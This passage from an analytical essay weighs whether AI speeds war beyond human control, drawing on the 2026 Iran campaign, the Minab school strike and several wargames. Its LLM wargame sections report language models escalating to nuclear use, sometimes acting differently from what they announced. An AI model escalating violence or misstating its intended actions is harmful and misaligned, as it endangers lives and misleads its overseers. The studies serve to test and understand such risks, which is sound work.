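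Horowitz thinks such an attack is harder than it sounds. Even after the attacker finds a launcher, it can move while the attacker passes on its location and the weapon flies. The attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at the same time, while the enemy tries to hide them. Drones that hunt submarines have little power and communicate poorly under water.

He worries most about North Korea, mentions Pakistan as another state that might find automation tempting, and is not much worried about the United States. Russia is a less certain case. It sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's and has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, but the little that is known suggests that it too is skeptical of leaving launch decisions to machines.

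In the interview, however, Horowitz also raised the possibility that AI could make conventional attacks so fast and accurate that every nuclear power except the United States, and perhaps Britain and France, might come to doubt its ability to launch a second strike. Russia and China have feared an American first strike for decades. Machine speed can therefore affect a government's confidence, because AI that threatens its launchers and headquarters makes it less sure that it could retaliate. A government can also lose confidence because it wrongly believes that a rival has this capability. Horowitz's condition is more useful for identifying who is in danger than for showing that the danger is small.

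A leader who wants control may even favour automation. An autocrat who suspects his officers might disobey a launch order may think software more reliable, and removing people from the chain of command gives him more power. Horowitz considers this a risk even where a state's nuclear forces are secure.

### Fast fighting and slow politics

Another objection is that fast combat does not necessarily make for a fast war. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) treat machine learning as a way of making prediction easier, where prediction means using data to fill in missing information. They argue that as prediction gets easier, the things it needs become more valuable, namely good data and judgment, which means deciding what matters and how much. Their National Interest article, *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, gives the example that software can forecast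 rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

An earlier paper, Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military work by these two needs.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines can take over, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
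| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

War aims, peace terms and the decision to widen a war are matters of strategy, where data are poor and people disagree about the goals. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that armies relying on AI will need more coordination, and that their enemies will attack the data and judgment the AI depends on. This would cause more delay and confusion and make wars less decisive. *Obstructive Warfare* similarly predicts that armies will move into cities to offset the enemy's speed, which would make wars longer.

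Boyd put great weight on orientation, a side's understanding of its situation, as well as on speed. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that in any real organization the steps of his decision loop run in parallel, with complicated feedback between them. Speeding up one step may therefore do little to speed up the whole loop. If assessing intelligence takes two hours of a ten-hour planning cycle, software that does it instantly still leaves eight hours of settling aims, consulting allies and moving aircraft.

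Part of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is dated. They wrote in 2020 that machine learning had advanced by improving prediction, not by coming closer to automating the human mind, but the Pentagon now wants AI agents to help plan whole campaigns. Goldfarb and Lindsay also recognized that people can sometimes specify their judgment in advance, so that one decision covers many cases. A government does this when it writes permissive rules of engagement in peacetime, and its forces can then fight at machine speed without anyone automating political decisions.

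Leaders who keep control of the political choices may still have to make them in a hurry, as the statesmen of 1914 did. If automated forces sink half a fleet overnight, the president still decides whether to widen the war, but with worse options. Horowitz replies that nuclear powers already plan for losing a conventional war, so even a rapid defeat would not necessarily break deterrence. He makes an exception for countries that run nuclear and conventional forces through the same command systems. In such a country, software searching for communications to destroy might hit a bunker that also relays nuclear orders, and so escalate the war inadvertently.

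The danger depends partly on how much people delegate to AI. Horowitz is fairly relaxed about autonomous aircraft that fly missions people have assigned. In the Texas National Security Review interview, he said people worry more about a commander who lets an algorithm choose the targets and weapons for a whole campaign, because the algorithm would replace human judgment and a mistake could spread further.

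### Whether armies can fight this fast

Both the hope for hyperwar and the fear of it assume that armed forces can build the necessary systems. Sam Bresnick's survey of Chinese experts for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), gives reasons to doubt that they can. He searched a Chinese academic database for articles from 2020 to 2022 on AI and weapons or deterrence, read 130 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of these, defense industry researchers 16 and civilian academics 12. The rest were by people who had other affiliations or gave none.

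Data was a basic problem for the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that it still kept some data on paper. China had not fought a war in over four decades, and other writers thought its exercises were too unlike real combat to make up for that. An official of a sensor industry alliance judged Chinese sensors to be well behind the best foreign ones. Communications links had too little bandwidth for drone video, and an enemy could jam them. Several experts also complained that the PLA lacked common standards and good ways to test AI, which gave soldiers little reason to trust it. Most thought the United States was ahead.

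Bresnick warns that the writers he studied may not know about secret programs and may censor themselves. Because he selected articles about obstacles, his study can identify problems but cannot show how much they hold the PLA back. The complaint that AI cannot handle abstract ideas also predates today's models. But better models would not remove other obstacles, such as records kept on paper and the difficulty of sending radio signals through seawater. A more recent survey by Wang and colleagues found that PLA writers still wanted a faster kill chain, though it does not show that the PLA has one.

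Such weaknesses may not slow the move to machine speed. Some of Bresnick's experts wanted more autonomy because communications were poor and a drone that cannot reach its operator has to act on its own. Allen and Husain used the same argument for taking the pilot out of the loop. An army short of data may deploy its systems anyway, which would give it the combination of clear goals and sparse data that Goldfarb and Lindsay associate with targeting errors.

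Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest when AI is good enough for enthusiasts to get it deployed but still unreliable. Slow progress would keep it out of important jobs, and fast progress might shorten the dangerous period. He cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers predicted, on average, that an algorithm capable of mathematical research was about 45 years away. AI reached that point in less than ten. Progress at that rate could make early-warning software reliable sooner. But it would also speed up the development of surveillance that might expose launchers and submarines, which would weaken the confidence on which Horowitz's reassurance depends.

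## What wargames, simulations and recent wars show

The American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest test so far of whether AI has made war too fast for people to control. It offers little evidence on whether haste causes escalation, because the two governments started the war deliberately. Researchers have turned to games and simulations to study that question.

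### Are people already being outpaced?

Software has outperformed or replaced people in a few narrow combat tasks. The defense analyst John Arquilla recounts in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that in August 2020 a program called Falco beat an elite American pilot in all five of their simulated F-16 dogfights. The simulator gave the program the other aircraft's exact position, which a real pilot would not have. Arquilla also describes Ukrainian drones that fly the last part of an attack by themselves. One operator guides several of them to the area and picks the targets, then software takes over. Software also takes over when Russian jamming cuts the radio link, so Ukrainian operators give up control partly because of bad communications and a shortage of operators, not only because people are slow.

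The war on Iran tested AI across a whole campaign. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can ask it for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have it rank them by importance. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the two allies struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and that they had struck 13,000 targets within a month.

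These figures encouraged some large claims. On the fourth day of the war, *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) reported that bombs could now drop "faster than the speed of thought". In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a more careful statement that AI tools turn "processes" that took hours or days into seconds. A process such as sorting intelligence is only one step in deciding to strike, and people still made the final decisions.

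How long did they have? Arquilla puts the average at around 500 targets a day and concludes that each one got "just under three minutes" of thought, in theory. He divides the 1,440 minutes in a day by 500, which would be right if one team had handled every target in turn. If several teams work in parallel, the sum is

minutes per target = 1,440 × number of teams ÷ targets per day

Twenty teams working around the clock would have had about 58 minutes per target, and about 29 on the first day. Arquilla does not say how many teams there were. Staff can also examine targets before a war begins, and neither calculation includes that time. His three-minute figure is therefore not evidence that anyone approved a strike in three minutes.

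His argument is stronger when he applies the same calculation to the future. He says the US Air Force wants AI to let it hit 1,000 targets an hour. If a team spent half an hour on each, 500 teams would have to be on duty at once, and armed forces buy this software partly to reduce the number of people they need. In an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, 20 soldiers with Maven handled the targeting work of a far larger staff, according to Vision of Humanity. The labor that software saves gives people more time to think only if commanders use it to check targets more carefully, rather than to strike more targets or cut staff.

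The pace does appear to have strained people during the war in Iran. Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at the British defense institute RUSI, said in its *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that commanders were under greater pressure "to create targets more quickly". Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely done what its programmers intended, and that the people behind it may be unable to keep up. These are informed opinions, but records of how long approvals took would make them more persuasive.

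On this evidence, the war fits Allen and Husain's broader 2018 definition of hyperwar but not their 2017 one, because people still approved the strikes.

The faster side did not get a quick victory either. O'Connor writes that nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Goldfarb and Lindsay would have expected this, since software that finds targets does not settle what the war is for. The outcome is weaker evidence that speed itself was at fault. Arquilla points out that bombing alone also failed in Korea and Vietnam, so a slower campaign might have done no better.

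Leaders did not lose control of the war either. About three months in, the moderator of a Council on Foreign Relations panel described something resembling a ceasefire, which both sides kept testing. Governments still had weeks to decide whether to continue fighting, however quickly individual strikes were approved.

### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, an American missile strike destroyed an elementary school next to a Revolutionary Guards compound in Minab, southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 180, most of them children. A United Nations mission counted 157 and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

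Published explanations differ mainly in how much they blame the software. Arquilla says that the AI relied on data from before the school opened a decade ago, and that the people in the loop did not take the time to check recent satellite images. The Decoder, drawing on Los Angeles Times reporting, puts more weight on databases that did not share information and on the targeting staff's failure to see an analyst's note that the site was a school.

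In September, Bloomberg learned that the Pentagon's own investigators had blamed outdated intelligence, late updates of satellite imagery and too much trust in AI, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the same investigation, adds staffing cuts. AI is therefore one of four reported causes, and the headline overstates its role. EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of US Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

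These explanations are compatible. Somebody could have failed to correct a record, which software then turned into a recommendation and an officer approved. Requiring human approval doesn't protect against this kind of error if the person sees the same wrong record as the machine.

The Pentagon has been slow to give its own account of the strike on the Iranian girls' school. By mid-March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, an official told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026), and a formal investigation had begun. Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Centcom then held on to it, according to Egypt Independent. In May the head of Centcom said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In July an Associated Press reconstruction found no final official account after more than 120 days (The Philadelphia Inquirer,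 2026), and lawmakers publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon then planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams (2026). It was still unpublished on 23 October.

Without the report, it is hard to know how much speed contributed to the deaths. If the school had been on a target list for months, officers had plenty of time to check a new photograph and didn't, and the fault lies in bad records and too few staff. If software proposed the site in the last hours before the attack, haste is a much better explanation. The date the site entered the list would largely settle which explanation is right.

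If analysts get one target in a thousand wrong, a campaign of 13,000 targets will include about 13 mistakes. Faster software raises that number by adding targets, even when it doesn't raise the error rate. Software could also lower the rate. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want every target automatically checked against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing anything odd. That check might well have flagged the school.

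The Minab strike was a terrible error in a high-tempo campaign, but it was not an accidental escalation, because the war had already begun when the missiles landed. Iran also had nothing like the Americans' Maven, so the campaign could not show what happens when two automated forces fight each other, the situation in the flash-war argument.

### Does less time cause escalation?

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND Corporation report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, gives an early result from a wargame. Human players worked through an imagined conflict in East Asia involving the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea, in which armed forces made wide use of AI and autonomous weapons. Players changed their weapons' level of autonomy to show resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

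The signalling is more interesting, because it gives leaders a reason to delegate even though they lose the chance to change their minds. The finding about speed is suggestive at most. It comes from a single game, with no comparison group playing the same crisis with slower weapons, and the people running any such exercise have to imagine how the machines would behave.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) replaced the human players with language models, which allowed more games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21. Their makers have since replaced all three with newer models.

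In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. It chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing its opponent's choice for that turn. Once a model reached the nuclear options, there was a 5 to 15% chance that an "accident" would push its action one to three steps higher, and its opponent could not tell that this was unintended.

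Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The wins and losses below exclude games that models played against themselves.

| | Open-ended | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |
| GPT-5.2, won and lost | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, won and lost | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, won and lost | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use | 17% of games | 100% of games |
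| All-out nuclear war, any model | never | three times |

The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. It held back and lost when there was no deadline, but when there was one it attacked late, often against opponents that had come to predict restraint. In two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and an accident escalated it. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in the third. The two accidents illustrate how much more dangerous a mistake is once a leader has already escalated most of the way.

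In the table, a "deadline" means that Payne told the models which turn would be the last and ended the game there, giving victory to whoever held more territory. The models went through the same steps in every turn with or without a deadline, so they did not have less time to think, and the table does not prove that time pressure causes nuclear war. The deadline instead meant that a losing side had no later turns in which to recover. GPT-5.2 gave this reason in one game, "there is no future turn to recover", and used a nuclear weapon on the last turn.

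A known last turn and a short time for each decision create different kinds of pressure. A leader facing an ultimatum that expires on Friday may have days to think and still gamble on Thursday night. An officer with four minutes to judge a radar warning has almost no time to think, but he has no known end point to act before. Payne tested something like the first case, while the worry about machine speed is mostly about the second. His last turn was also safer than any real deadline, because a model that attacked on it faced no retaliation afterwards.

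The difference cannot be attributed to the deadline alone, because Payne also used different stories under the two conditions. He concedes that he cannot fully separate the effects of the stories from those of the deadline. In one deadline story, he told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, he told them that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. The scoring favored escalation throughout, because the side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory.

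At least one side also reached the level of tactical nuclear use in eight of the nine open-ended games, which had no deadline. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. All twelve games with deadlines reached that level, so the total was 20 of 21, or the 95% that Payne reports. His count includes some higher steps on the escalation ladder that are threats rather than attacks.

How the models are instructed also matters. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reused an earlier wargame in which one model plays eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each action has a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little training against harmful answers, and ran each version ten times.

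The average score was 6.37 with the ordinary settings. Making the model's choices less random cut it by 48%, to 3.33. Telling the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut it by 57%, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Violence still grew over the 14 days, but more slowly.

The two researchers conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one small model in one scenario, and their scores do not show whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would look like a success. They did not vary time pressure, but one comparison is indirectly relevant. In another version, the model wrote up to 250 words about balancing its goals against the risk of provoking others, the same limit as for the de-escalation notes, and this cut the score by only 28%.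 What the model thought about seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it stopped to think. Because a machine can write such a note in seconds, the time it takes is a poor measure of how carefully it has considered an action, though time is still a fair measure for the person who has to approve it.

None of these three studies varied how much time the same players had to handle the same crisis. That experiment would test the claim directly and would be cheap, at least with language models.

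### Can states slow things down?

A state can slow down alone when its enemy is slower. Iran could not find and strike targets nearly as fast as the United States, so the Americans could usually have taken another hour over a fixed building with little added risk, but not over a missile launcher about to fire. Slowing down alone is riskier against an equally fast enemy, which is why proposals for the United States and China involve both countries.

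In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their joint statement is not a treaty and has no means of inspection. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz still treats it as evidence that the two countries share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war. The agreement does not give a president with five minutes to respond any more time, but it does rule out leaving the response to a machine. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States had gone further, promising a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out. Extending the joint statement in that way would also protect jobs like Petrov's, which inform the decision.

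The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader and also not binding. Sixty countries have endorsed it, by Horowitz's count. China and Russia had not done so by the end of 2024, so it did not then cover the rivalries that cause most concern. Under it, states should test their systems, train people to resist automation bias and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Good testing may prevent a false alarm, and an off switch can stop a fault from spreading if somebody notices in time, but neither gives leaders more time in a crisis. The Pentagon's January 2026 instruction to remove delays in testing also works against the declaration.

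Arquilla would go further than either document. He wants every nuclear power to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and to build that rule into any AI connected to systems that can authorize a launch. A government that believed its rival's promise could risk waiting out an ambiguous warning, which would add more time than any other proposal. He thinks verification would be no harder than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which seems optimistic for a rule written in software.

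Horowitz proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which states had not adopted as of 2026. He modeled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for close encounters between their warships and agreed to hold regular talks about incidents. The new agreement would give states a forum for sharing information about the military systems they deploy that use machine learning. These talks would help officers recognize malfunctions, but a forum that meets once a year would not help in the middle of a crisis.

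It could add decision time if it also copied the older agreement's rules about distance. If two drones fly toward each other at 300 kilometers an hour each, the gap between them shrinks by 10 kilometers every minute. Keeping them 20 kilometers farther apart therefore gives the people supervising them two more minutes before a swerve can look like an attack, which is enough for a phone call if the line is already open. Each side could check that the other was keeping the rule by watching where its drones flew, without inspecting their software.
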